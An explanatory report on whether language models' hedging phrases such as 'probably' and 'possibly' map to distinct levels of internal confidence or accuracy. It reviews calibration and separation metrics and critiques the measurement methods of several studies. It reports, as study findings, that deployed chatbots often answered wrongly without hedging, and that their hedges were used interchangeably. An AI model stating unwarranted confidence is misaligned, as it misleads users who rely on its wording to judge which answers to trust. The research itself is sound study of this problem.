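# Whether hedging phrases in language model answers carry distinct levels of confidence

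## Hedging phrases, confidence and the question of separation

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often qualify their answers with hedging phrases, which are words or phrases such as "probably", "might" and "I think" that mark how sure the speaker is. Papers on language models also call them epistemic markers. People use these phrases as a rough scale, with "almost certainly" near the top and "possibly" well below it, but it is much less clear that a language model's phrases form a scale. Studies from 2025 and 2026 collected the answers in which a model used each phrase, averaged the model's confidence or accuracy on those answers, and found that the averages for different phrases were close together. A user who trusts a "probably" more than a "possibly" may therefore be reacting to a difference in wording that reflects very little difference in the model's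 confidence or accuracy.

### One question, three answers

A model asked what year Barack Obama was born might reply that he was born in 1961, that he was probably born in 1961, or that he was possibly born in 1961. The underlying claim is the same and true in all three replies, but most English speakers would accept the first and perhaps look up the third. Looking it up makes sense only if the model tends to write "possibly" in different circumstances from those in which it writes "probably". The choice of word could instead depend on the topic, the way the user put the question, or chance. To find out, someone has to gather many answers, sort them by phrase, and compare each phrase with something outside the wording.

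One candidate is the model's internal confidence, an estimate between 0 and 1 of how sure the model is of a statement. Researchers derive it from the model's behaviour or internals, not its wording. They usually use sampling consistency, which means asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. The phrase average is the mean internal confidence of the sentences in which a model uses a given phrase. Liu and Cohan (2026) call this marker internal confidence (MIC) in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* If "probably" appears in four sentences with internal confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, its phrase average is 0.75.

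Another candidate is phrase accuracy, the share of answers containing a given phrase that are correct. If three of those four answers are right, the phrase accuracy of "probably" is also 0.75. Jiayu Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) call this marker confidence in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*. The name is a little misleading, because the calculation only counts correct answers and does not measure confidence.

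The last candidate is the probability that readers take a phrase to express. Researchers measure it by asking people, and their answers differ a good deal.

A phrase can match one of these and miss the others. A model that has absorbed a common error from its training text might give the same wrong answer nineteen times out of twenty, without a hedge. The wording then fits the model's internal confidence but not its accuracy. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such cases "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them. Another model's repeated answers might agree almost every time across a batch of hard questions, yet be right on only 70% of them. If it puts "probably" in front of each answer, the phrase understates its internal confidence but serves a reader who takes "probably" to mean about 70%. A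 third model might write "perhaps" whenever its repeated answers nearly always agree, and nearly always be right when it does so. The phrase fits both the internal confidence and the accuracy, but readers who take "perhaps" in its usual sense will discard good answers.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, report two measured gaps between a model's own confidence and the confidence people place in its answers. The "calibration gap" is the difference in how reliable the two are, and the "discrimination gap" is the difference in how well they separate likely right answers from likely wrong ones. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 open models in seven languages and concluded that internal confidence, the confidence a model puts into words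 and the confidence people perceive do not align.

A user who wants to avoid wrong answers cares whether a hedging phrase matches the answer's accuracy, while one who wants an honest report of the model's state cares whether it matches the model's internal confidence. Yona and colleagues think matching internal confidence is the more attainable goal because it depends only on the model, not on the facts. On their account, "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again.

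### Calibration and separation

A model is calibrated when its stated or assigned confidence matches how often it is right. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition, by which 45 out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.45 should be correct. A hedging phrase contains no number, so someone must assign it one before its calibration can be assessed. That number can come from readers or from the model's own record.

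Separation is how well the confidence behind one phrase can be distinguished from the confidence behind another. Papers call it discriminability or discrimination, though they often use those words more narrowly, for telling right answers from wrong ones. A model can be perfectly calibrated and have no separation. For example, two models might each answer the same 1,000 questions, get 800 right, and use the same phrases equally often.

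| Wording | Answers | Right answers, model A | Right answers, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 500 | 400 (80%) | 480 (96%) |
| "Probably" | 300 | 240 (80%) | 240 (80%) |
| "Possibly" | 200 | 160 (80%) | 80 (40%) |

If readers of model A have learned to take every wording to mean 80%, the calibration is perfect, but the wording doesn't help a reader with time to check only 200 answers choose which ones to check. Checking all the "possibly" answers would catch 40 of the 200 errors, the same number that checking 200 answers at random would catch on average. Checking model B's "possibly" answers would catch 120.

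Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Its scores are perfectly calibrated but can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. They apply the same reasoning to wording, writing that a model that hedges everything equally "provides no signal".

The opposite failure is milder. Suppose readers of model B take an unhedged answer to mean 99%, "probably" to mean 90% and "possibly" to mean 70%. They trust the model too much at every level, but they still check the least reliable answers first. Their mistake is also easy to correct by telling them that this model's "possibly" means 40%. Relabelling doesn't help with model A, because its answers are equally good whichever of the three wordings it uses. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the phrases separate better answers from worse ones before asking what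 number each phrase should carry.

Two statistics recur in the literature, the coefficient of variation (CV) and AUROC. The CV is the standard deviation of a set of values divided by their mean, so a low CV across phrases means that their values are close together. It is 0 across the three accuracies of model A and about 0.33 across those of model B. AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn case of one kind scores higher than one of another kind, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. When right answers are compared with wrong ones and answers are scored by their wording, the AUROC is 0.5 for model A and about 0.83 for model B.

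Even with a fairly respectable AUROC, a model may have to withhold many correct answers to avoid errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with a 25% error rate, well-calibrated confidence scores and an AUROC of 0.71. To bring the error rate down to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would have to discard 52% of its correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still discard about 28%. Yona and colleagues report that the confidence scores researchers have extracted from models on factual questions mostly have AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85. These figures are for numerical scores, and a phrase chosen to reflect such a score probably won't separate correct answers from errors any better than the score does.

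The first of two complications is that some studies, including Liu and Cohan's, count the unhedged answer (one with no hedging phrase) as a phrase of its own. If model B were changed so that "probably" and "possibly" were both right 64% of the time, it would still get 800 questions right, and its AUROC would fall only from about 0.83 to 0.75. A user could tell something from whether an answer was hedged, but nothing from which hedge it used. So a model can have a decent overall AUROC even if its hedging phrases are interchangeable.

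The other is that an average doesn't show the spread around it. A phrase can average 0.8 because all its sentences have an internal confidence near 0.8, or because three sentences are at 1.0 for every one at 0.2. If another phrase averages 0.7, the two are easy to tell apart when the sentences cluster tightly around each average, but very hard otherwise.

### Why developers want phrases at all

Given these difficulties, a developer might prefer to show users a number instead of hedging phrases. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) describes the drawbacks of each way of getting one. The probabilities that a model assigns to each successive piece of text take little computation to use, but companies that sell access to their models typically hide these probabilities. Sampling consistency doesn't need access to the model's internals, but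 it requires many answers to every question. Asking the model for a percentage takes only one answer, though people don't normally ask for a confidence score with their question. The percentage may also be unreliable. In Terranova and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, stated percentages had the worst calibration of all the methods, including hedging phrases, and the models favoured multiples of five.

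A hedging phrase is part of the answer, so reading it requires no extra work and no access to the model's internals. It also suits conversation and can include a reason for the doubt, as in "if my information is up to date".

At least one large developer has made phrases the default. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), instructs the model to express uncertainty in conversational language and to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless a user or developer requests them. (OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently on August 18, 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).) For an answer the model favours but may well have wrong, the 2025 text suggests "I think", "I believe" and "It might be", without indicating that one should signal more doubt than another. It suggests "I don't know" and "I'm not sure"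 for when the model has no leading guess. A model that followed this guidance would hedge when it should but could still use its hedges interchangeably.

A hedging phrase saves computation only after researchers have established what level of confidence it indicates in the model that produced it. Liu and Cohan treat sampling consistency as an offline diagnostic for this purpose. Researchers sample repeated answers during the study, and reading the phrase in later use takes almost no extra computation. This works if the relation between phrase and confidence stays the same after it is measured.

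### From human meanings to a private scale

Research on how language models put uncertainty into words is recent. Ulmer and colleagues found 53 relevant papers, none earlier than 2022, and trace much of the interest to two papers from that year. Lin, Hilton and Evans had a model state its confidence as a percentage, then trained it to do so more accurately. Mielke and colleagues trained a separate predictor of whether the model was right and used its output to control how confidently the model phrased its answer.

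For a while, the obvious problem was that models rarely hedged. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that publicly deployed models tended not to express uncertainty even when their answers were wrong. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from a snippet. ChatGPT answered incorrectly 67% of the time and hedged in only 7.5% of its responses.

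When models did hedge, researchers judged the hedges by what people would take them to mean. The clearest example is Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, who scored each claim on two scales from 0 to 1. "Decisiveness" is the probability that a reader, going only by the response, would give to the claim being true. The other score is the model's internal confidence, from sampling consistency. For a response with a single claim,

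faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|.

Under an ordinary prompt, the Gemini and GPT models of the time answered decisively whether or not their repeated answers agreed. When instructed to hedge if uncertain, they sometimes did, but their hedges were only weakly related to their internal confidence. The best result was 0.70 on a version of the score that weights all confidence levels equally, compared with about 0.5 for a model that ignores its own confidence.

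This is good evidence that those models did not hedge as a careful person would, but they could still have had a private scale, a stable relation of their own between phrases and levels of confidence, whatever the phrases mean to people. Suppose a model replies "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure". Readers put the confidence expressed at 0.5, but every repeated answer also gives 1961, so the model's internal confidence is 1. The faithfulness score is 0.5, a heavy penalty for needless hedging. Yet if the model uses that wording whenever its repeated answers agree, and other wordings elsewhere, anyone who knew this habit could tell the model's confidence from its wording.

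Jiayu Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that a departure from human usage doesn't by itself show that a model's hedging phrases are useless, because people don't fully agree about what such phrases mean. They looked for a consistent relation between phrases and accuracy. In 2026, Liu and Cohan adapted the idea and looked for a relation between phrases and the model's internal confidence. In their example, a model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently when its internal confidence is high.

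A model's private scale of hedging phrases must meet two requirements. Different phrases must stand for different levels of confidence (separation), and each phrase must keep its level from one task to the next. If "perhaps" goes with a confidence of 0.9 on film trivia and 0.5 on school science, a user who learned its meaning from film trivia will be misled on school science. These requirements are weaker than agreement with human meanings, because a model whose phrases reliably matched what people understand by them would already have a scale. A model that fails to keep any scale of its own therefore also fails the older test of agreement with human meanings.

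Passing the weaker test would help some users more than others. A developer who has measured the scale, or a program that reads the model's output, can translate "perhaps" into a confidence of 0.9 and act on it. An ordinary reader doesn't know the scale and would be misled by a "perhaps" that means 0.9.

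## Measuring the confidence behind each phrase

Liu and Cohan calculated an average for each phrase for 13 models on 11 sets of questions, using up to 5,000 questions from each set. Two other language models did much of the sorting and scoring, and small decisions about their instructions affect what the averages mean.

### From a question to a phrase average

Liu and Cohan first give the model under study a standing instruction to answer briefly and accurately and to convey uncertainty in words, with at most one hedging phrase per sentence. They also ask for "only your hedged answer", with no exception for easy questions. Requiring a hedge every time may itself push the phrases' averages closer together.

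A standard language-processing program splits each answer into sentences, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, lists the hedging phrases in each sentence. Liu and Cohan discard any sentence with two or more phrases so they don't have to decide which phrase the confidence belongs to. Sentences with no hedging phrase count as unhedged answers. The second model also merges variants of the same phrase, such as "possible" and "possibly", or "I am fairly certain" and "fairly certain".

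To estimate internal confidence, the model under study answers the same question 20 more times. A judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, takes each sentence of the original answer and decides whether it is consistent with each of the 20 new answers. A "yes" scores 0 and a "no" scores 1. "Not applicable", for a new answer that doesn't bear on the sentence, scores 0.5. If x₁ to x₂₀ are these scores, then

internal confidence of a sentence = 1 − (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀) / 20.

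The phrase average follows directly:

phrase average = (sum of the internal confidence of every sentence containing the phrase) / (number of those sentences).

Liu and Cohan calculate this average separately for each model and each set of questions, so "probably" can have 11 different averages for a single model. They leave out phrases that the model used fewer than ten times.

Four invented sentences are enough to show the arithmetic, though they would fall short of the ten-use minimum.

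| Sentence | Yes | Not applicable | No | Internal confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film was probably released in 1994. | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0.90 | Yes |
| The author was probably born in Lyon. | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0.70 | Yes |
| The main gas in air is probably oxygen. | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | No |
| The bridge probably opened in 1931. | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0.30 | No |

For the Lyon sentence, the four "not applicable" verdicts add 2 and the four "no" verdicts add 4, so the internal confidence is 1 − 6/20 = 0.70. The phrase average for "probably" is (0.90 + 0.70 + 1.00 + 0.30) / 4 = 0.725.

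The scoring rule comes from *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether models' wording matches their internal confidence. *MetaFaith* uses 20 new answers because earlier work had found little improvement beyond that number, and notes that ten are generally enough in similar set-ups.

### Counting correct answers instead

Jiayu Liu and colleagues skipped the repeated answers and compared each answer with an answer key. Their formula is

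phrase accuracy = (number of correct answers containing the phrase) / (number of answers containing the phrase).

In the table above, two of the four answers are correct, so the phrase accuracy of "probably" is 0.50, well below its phrase average of 0.725. Most of the difference comes from the sentence about oxygen. The main gas in air is nitrogen, but the model consistently gets this wrong, and sampling consistency can't detect an error that the model repeats.

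Phrase accuracy doesn't show how consistent the model was. If a phrase has an accuracy of 60%, the model might have given the same answer to each question on every attempt, or its answers might have varied. Phrase accuracy also requires questions with known answers, which rules out much of what people ask chatbots. The phrase average doesn't need an answer key, but it requires 20 extra answers per question and a judge's verdict on every sentence.

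The two studies also set up their questions differently. Jiayu Liu and colleagues tested seven models on seven sets of yes/no and multiple-choice questions. The model had to answer first and then add one hedging phrase, so the answer was already fixed when it chose the phrase. In Liu and Cohan's study the phrase often comes first, as in "It is likely that", and may influence the answer that follows. Jiayu Liu and colleagues also turned a set of maths word problems into yes/no questions by proposing an answer, correct in half the cases and random in the rest, and asking whether it was right. Checking an answer is a different task from finding one, and probably easier when the proposed answer is far off. In one example, the model has to reject 223 when the solution is 624.

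Yes/no questions also limit how low we should expect a phrase's accuracy to be. A model that guesses is right about half the time, so a phrase it reserves for pure guesses should have an accuracy near 50%, or 25% if there are four options. Jiayu Liu and colleagues found few phrases with accuracies below 10% and took this as a failure to express uncertainty. I'd put little weight on that for the yes/no sets, where an accuracy below 10% would mean that the opposite of the model's answer was right more than 90% of the time. Sampling consistency has a similar floor, since two random answers to a yes/no question agree half the time. Both measures can fall much lower on open questions, such as who wrote a given film.

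Phrase accuracy also needs more data than the phrase average, because each answer counts as either 1 or 0, while the scores in the phrase average are graded. Jiayu Liu and colleagues put the margin of error for phrase accuracy at about 23 percentage points for a phrase with ten uses, 10 points with 50 uses and 5 points with 200. For a phrase that is right half the time, the usual 95% margin at ten uses is about 31 points. For the phrase average, ten sentences give a margin of about 0.11 if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.17. Both studies set a lenient minimum of ten uses, but many phrases have well over ten. The mean number of sentences per phrase average was about 300 for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and about 520 for GPT-5.

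### Other estimates of internal confidence

When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the most direct measure of its confidence is the probability it assigns to that letter. Sampling, which means asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers, estimates this probability with some noise. If the model gives B a probability of 0.7 and its developer hasn't altered the sampling settings, about 14 of 20 answers will be B. Terranova and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions these probabilities matched accuracy better than sampling, hedging phrases or stated percentages did.

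The advantage shrinks in the situations where people would want to study hedging. Terranova and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect. For letter probabilities, the error was 0.11 when models only chose an option and 0.28 when they also had to describe their confidence in words. Free-form answers have no option letter, so Terranova and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the pieces of text in the answer. In a check on mid-sized models, this average had an error of 0.54, compared with 0.49 for hedging phrases. They explain that the average reflects how fluent the text is, so a correct answer in unusual wording can score below a false one in common wording. These results concern agreement with accuracy and don't show which method best captures the model's own confidence, but a score that depends on fluency is a poor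 candidate for measuring either.

Another option is a probe, a small classifier that makes predictions from the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Probes need access to those numbers, so outside researchers can't use them on the GPT and Gemini models that Liu and Cohan tested. A probe trained to tell true statements from false ones also estimates accuracy rather than confidence, so a good one would give the oxygen answer a low score despite 20 agreements out of 20. If the probe reads the sentence after the model has written the hedge, it may simply detect the hedge, which would make the phrases look well separated even if the confidence behind them didn't differ.

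Sampling avoids these problems and works with free-form text, but it still fails in several situations:

- **The answers don't vary enough.** Sampling relies on a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each answer. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time and appears certain of everything. Liu and Cohan used 1.0 for most models but the developer's recommended settings for the Qwen3 family, so a confidence of 0.8 may not mean quite the same thing across their models. In *MetaFaith* the repeated answers came from beam search, a method that keeps the most probable texts instead of drawing them at random, and the share that agree need not match the model's probabilities.
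- **The question has two readings.** If two films share a title, a model that knows both may alternate between their directors. Its answers disagree because of the question, not because it is unsure of the facts. In 2024 Yona and colleagues tried to exclude such questions for this reason, but admitted that their filter for one of the two sets might be imperfect.
- **The answers differ in detail.** A model might say that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu in half its answers and in Hawaii in the other half. A rule that requires answers to mean the same thing would report low confidence. Yona and colleagues avoid this by counting only contradictions, and there are none here.

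Liu, Yona and colleagues tried other measures of confidence in preliminary experiments and dropped them because those measures aligned poorly with how decisive the wording was. This is a questionable way to choose a measure for testing whether wording and confidence align. The choice should favour agreement, so it probably didn't cause the poor agreement they reported. Still, measuring a new model's phrases with a second method would be worthwhile wherever its developer allows access.

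### Where errors enter

Twenty repeated answers give only a rough estimate for a single sentence. If each new answer has a 0.7 chance of agreeing with the sentence, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 0.10, so a measured confidence anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9 would be unsurprising. But the error is unbiased, so it largely cancels when averaged over many sentences. With 100 such sentences, it contributes a standard error of only about 0.01 to the phrase average.

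Sampling noise makes the scores behind each phrase look more scattered than they are. In Qwen3-32B's answers to PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and works, the sentences with "likely" had an average confidence of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.17. If the model had been exactly 63% sure of every sentence, scoring each one with 20 samples would still have produced a standard deviation of about 0.11. Removing this noise leaves a true standard deviation of roughly 0.13. The confidence levels behind two phrases therefore overlap less than their raw scores do, but taking more samples would not move their averages further apart.

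Mistakes in identifying phrases pull their average confidence levels closer together. Suppose that the true averages are 0.9 for "probably" and 0.5 for "possibly", that the model uses the two phrases equally often, and that the extraction step assigns a fifth of each phrase's sentences to the other. The measured averages are then 0.82 and 0.58, so the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.24. If the extraction step merges the two phrases completely, only one average remains and there is no gap to measure.

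Liu and Cohan checked the extraction step against their own annotation of 300 samples. Of the phrases the second model listed, 97% were right, and it missed none. These figures give little evidence about the accuracy of merging, which comes afterwards. The merging instructions forbid combining phrases with clearly different confidence levels, such as "probably" and "possibly". However, they also call for merging "most possibly" with "most likely", which seems to conflict with that rule. They call for the shortest form of each phrase, with as few adjectives and adverbs as possible, but in English those words often express the degree of confidence, as in "almost certain" or "highly likely". Anyone repeating the study should check the merged groups by hand, which is a small job because there are far fewer distinct phrases than sentences.

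Jiayu Liu and colleagues had each model extract the hedging phrases from its own answers, and used GPT-4o-mini where that failed. They inspected a subset and found that most models could do this. But weaker models may extract phrases less accurately, so some of the apparent difference between two models' phrases could come from how well each model extracted them.

A fixed word list avoids these problems. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes one with 12 entries, including "might", "perhaps", "probably" and "likely". Its matching rule skips an entry if one of the three words before it is a negation such as "not" or "never". Anyone can rerun the list and get the same result, and no model decides which phrases to merge. But the list omits "I think" and "I'm not sure", which are common in chatbot answers, and "most likely" is counted as "likely". The "could"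 in "I could not find the author" would also be counted, because the rule only checks for negation before the word.

Researchers also disagree about which words count as hedges. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) counts "often", "typically" and "sometimes" as uncertainty markers, along with "approximately" and "roughly". Liu and Cohan's extraction step also treated "often" as a hedge. One of their GPT-5 examples is "Colder oceans are often more hostile to algae and cytoplankton", which has an internal confidence of 0.25, although "often" averages 0.89 in the same set of questions. I don't think "often" is a hedge in this sentence. It describes frequency, and a speaker can be sure that something happens often. Counting such words as hedges brings sentences that express no doubt into the analysis.

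The "not applicable" verdicts compress the scores in a different way, because each one pulls a sentence's score towards 0.5. If 30% of the verdicts behind two phrases are "not applicable", true averages of 0.9 and 0.5 become 0.78 and 0.50, and the gap falls from 0.40 to 0.28. When the share differs between phrases, the gap can shrink or grow. If a phrase tends to appear in side remarks, which most new answers won't mention, its average will move towards 0.5 however confident the model is in those remarks.

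No treatment of these cases is obviously right. Suppose that 8 of 20 new answers agree with a sentence, 2 contradict it and 10 decline to answer. Liu and Cohan's rule gives a confidence of 0.65 if the judge marks the ten as "not applicable". Yona and colleagues told their judge to treat an evasive answer as "no contradiction", which gives 0.90. Leaving the ten out gives 0.80. I am most wary of 0.90, because a model that declines to answer half the time doesn't seem 90% confident. However, 0.65 depends partly on the number chosen for "not applicable".

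### What the score means when the sentence expresses doubt

Some of Liu and Cohan's examples look wrong at first. When asked about a person's birthplace, Qwen3-32B replied, "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia." The measured internal confidence of this sentence is 1.00, which would be strange if it measured how sure the model is that Vujović was born in Belgrade.

The judge's instructions may explain this. The judge sees a new answer and the whole original sentence, including the hedge, and decides whether they are consistent. A sentence that expresses uncertainty about Belgrade is consistent with a new answer of "possibly Belgrade", with a refusal to name a birthplace, and arguably with an answer that names another town. A sentence that claims very little is hard to contradict, so it can score highly even if the new answers differ from one another. The score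 may then measure how reliably the model expresses doubt, which is nearly the opposite of what a reader would take "internal confidence" to mean.

This can't happen with every such sentence, since "uncertain" has a phrase average of only 0.35 in the same set of questions. But a minority of sentences would be enough to shift an average. If a phrase of strong doubt should average 0.30, and a fifth of its sentences score 1.00 for this reason, the measured average becomes 0.44. The error raises the averages of the weakest phrases but not the strongest, so it narrows the range.

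In their 2024 version of the method, Yona and colleagues removed the hedge by reducing each answer to its bare claim, which here would be "Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade". A judge, which was also given the question, then looked for contradictions between the bare claims. Liu and Cohan's judge isn't given the question, which must make short answers hard to assess. For example, one of GPT-5's answers, with a confidence of 1.00, was "It was likely Brent", and the judge can't tell from that sentence what Brent did.

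Scores are harder to interpret when a sentence declines to answer. When asked who wrote *Pen*, Qwen3-32B replied that the author was "likely unknown or unspecified" without more context, and added that the title might refer to a specific book. The answer as a whole scored 0.76. New answers agree with it if they also decline and contradict it if they name an author, so the score reflects how consistently the model declines. This is a useful kind of confidence when a question really has no answer, as in one of the sets that Liu and Cohan used, but it is not confidence in any particular author. The phrase average for "likely" combines sentences of this kind with sentences that give an answer, such as "It was likely Brent".

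Yona and colleagues excluded declined answers from their scores. Models declined to answer about 1% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 10% when the prompt asked them to hedge if uncertain. Excluding these answers keeps the meaning of the score clear but omits some of the cases in which the model was least sure.

Liu and Cohan tested their judge against human annotators on 300 examples. The judge matched the human verdicts 98% of the time, and the resulting confidence scores had a rank correlation of 0.99. But the annotators worked from the same instruction as the judge, so the agreement shows that the judge applies the instruction much as a person would. It doesn't show whether the instruction measures confidence in the underlying claim.

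A new study can easily fix most of these faults. It can give the judge the question along with the bare claim, and put declined answers in their own category. It should report the share of "not applicable" verdicts next to each phrase average. It should also calculate the averages three ways, with those verdicts scored as 0.5, counted as agreement, and left out, which requires no new answers from the model. If the gap between "probably" and "possibly" depends heavily on how those verdicts are treated, the data don't yet support a claim about the model's use of either phrase.

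## Testing whether two phrases really differ

Suppose a model's phrase average is 0.66 for "probably" and 0.50 for "possibly". The gap of 0.16 could be an accident of a small sample, or it could be real but of limited use if the scores behind the two averages overlap heavily. The averages alone aren't enough to check either possibility. Liu and Cohan published one table with the extra detail needed, covering six phrases that Qwen3-32B used on 11 sets of questions. Each entry gives a phrase average and the standard deviation of the sentence scores behind it.

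| Dataset | probably | likely | presumably | apparently | might | possibly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.66 ± 0.18 | 0.63 ± 0.17 | 0.59 ± 0.16 | 0.56 ± 0.13 | 0.55 ± 0.17 | 0.50 ± 0.16 |
| SimpleQA | 0.58 ± 0.16 | 0.57 ± 0.16 | 0.56 ± 0.16 | 0.60 ± 0.13 | 0.61 ± 0.14 | 0.50 ± 0.15 |
| AmbigNQ | 0.77 ± 0.12 | 0.77 ± 0.12 | 0.77 ± 0.11 | 0.75 ± 0.18 | 0.67 ± 0.14 | 0.59 ± 0.18 |
| SelfAware | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.91 ± 0.07 | 0.88 ± 0.08 | 0.89 ± 0.10 |
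| TruthfulQA | 0.88 ± 0.09 | 0.88 ± 0.09 | 0.86 ± 0.12 | 0.86 ± 0.10 | 0.84 ± 0.12 | 0.84 ± 0.13 |
| HaluEval | 0.67 ± 0.24 | 0.66 ± 0.17 | 0.55 ± 0.19 | 0.56 ± 0.21 | 0.46 ± 0.21 | 0.24 ± 0.17 |
| WNLI | 0.87 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.11 | 0.74 ± 0.10 | 0.86 ± 0.14 | 0.55 ± 0.12 | 0.46 ± 0.15 |
| SciQ | 0.96 ± 0.10 | 0.96 ± 0.10 | 0.99 ± 0.04 | 0.93 ± 0.08 | 0.86 ± 0.10 | 0.86 ± 0.11 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.92 ± 0.97 | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.96 ± 0.09 | 0.88 ± 0.08 | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.86 ± 0.09 |
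| MMLU | 0.94 ± 0.14 | 0.92 ± 0.18 | 0.91 ± 0.19 | 0.90 ± 0.20 | 0.87 ± 0.11 | 0.85 ± 0.17 |
| SuperGLUE | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.93 ± 0.03 | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.91 ± 0.06 | 0.82 ± 0.11 | 0.85 ± 0.09 |

PopQA, SimpleQA and AmbigNQ contain questions with short factual answers. SelfAware mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. HaluEval and WNLI contain yes-or-no questions, HaluEval about whether a given response contains a hallucination and WNLI about whether one sentence follows from another. SciQ, ARC-Challenge and MMLU consist of exam-style questions, and SuperGLUE combines several tests of language understanding.

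The standard deviation of 0.97 for "probably" on ARC-Challenge must be a misprint, because scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.92 can't have a standard deviation above 0.27. Calculations that need this number leave the dataset out. The results also depend on which phrases were tested. Liu and Cohan picked these six at random, and the table has no unhedged answers and no phrase of strong doubt such as "uncertain". Except where the text credits a source, the figures for Qwen3-32B below are this report's own calculations from the table's rounded values.

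### The coefficient of variation and its faults

The published measure of how far apart the phrases are is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the phrases' values divided by their mean. Jiayu Liu and colleagues applied it to phrase accuracy, and Liu and Cohan later applied it to phrase averages. Both studies calculated the CV for each dataset, averaged the results and took a low value to mean that the model barely distinguishes its phrases.

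On PopQA, the six averages have a standard deviation of 0.053 and a mean of 0.58, so the CV is about 0.09. On SciQ, the standard deviation is 0.050 and the mean is 0.93, so the CV is about 0.05. By this measure, the phrases are better separated on PopQA. The standard deviations here use the number of phrases as the divisor. Some software uses one less, which would raise both CVs by about 10%.

But the same data can also be expressed as doubt, which is one minus confidence. On SciQ, "probably" then has an average doubt of 0.04 and "possibly" 0.14. The standard deviation across the six phrases is still 0.050, but the mean is now only 0.07, so the CV rises to about 0.68. On PopQA it rises only to about 0.13. SciQ now appears to have much better separation than PopQA, although the model and its answers are the same. We have no reason to prefer confidence to doubt as the starting point, so we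 can't use the CV to tell which dataset has the better-separated phrases.

The trouble comes from dividing by the mean, which makes sense for a quantity such as income that has a natural zero and no upper limit. Confidence has limits at both ends. Health economists have the same problem with vaccination rates, which they can report as the share of children vaccinated or unvaccinated. *When the technical is also normative* gives an example in which a standard index of inequality between richer and poorer people is 0.095 for a distribution of health and −0.152 for the same distribution expressed as ill-health. Switching from health to ill-health should reverse the index's sign without changing its size.

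A high mean also limits the CV. If six phrases average 0.93, as on SciQ, the largest possible CV is about 0.18, with five phrases at 1.00 and the sixth at 0.56. On PopQA, the limit is about 0.77. A model that becomes more consistent in its answers will therefore tend to have a lower CV even if it chooses its phrases just as carefully. Liu and Cohan considered a related objection, that the CVs might be low because the confidence scores covered a narrow range. They found that the scores generally ran from 0 to 1 and that the width of the range had little relation to the CV. These findings don't address the objection about the mean, since a few low scores can extend the range to 0 while the mean stays above 0.9.

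It is also unclear what coefficient of variation (CV) should count as low. Jiayu Liu and colleagues wanted phrases to cover the scale fairly evenly, and concluded from an average CV just under 0.2 that the phrases were highly concentrated. However, many phrases spread evenly between 50% and 100% accuracy would have a CV of 0.19. That is about the widest spread anyone could expect on yes/no questions, which made up three of their seven datasets. For questions with four options, phrases spread evenly from 25% to 100% would have a CV of 0.35, so the same result would be stronger evidence of concentration.

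The CV weights every phrase equally, however often the model uses it. Adding "uncertain", which averages 0.35 on PopQA, to the six phrases raises the CV from 0.09 to 0.17, and would do so whether the model had used it ten times or a thousand. Two studies of the same model could therefore get quite different CVs just by treating rare phrases differently.

Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2025), in *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables*, propose measuring inequality as a share of the maximum possible for a given mean. Dividing the standard deviation by its maximum for that mean gives about 0.12 for PopQA and 0.31 for SciQ, whether the scores measure confidence or doubt. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. When Permanyer and colleagues compared countries' hepatitis B immunisation rates from 1990 to 2012, the coefficient of variation fell steadily as the average rate rose,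 while the standard deviation rose and then fell. Their normalised measure was stable at first and fell later.

After normalising, the ranking no longer depends on how the data are expressed, but it still uses only each phrase's average. Two phrases with averages of 0.66 and 0.50 would get the same result whether the values for their sentences were tightly clustered or spread across the whole scale.

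### How far two phrases overlap

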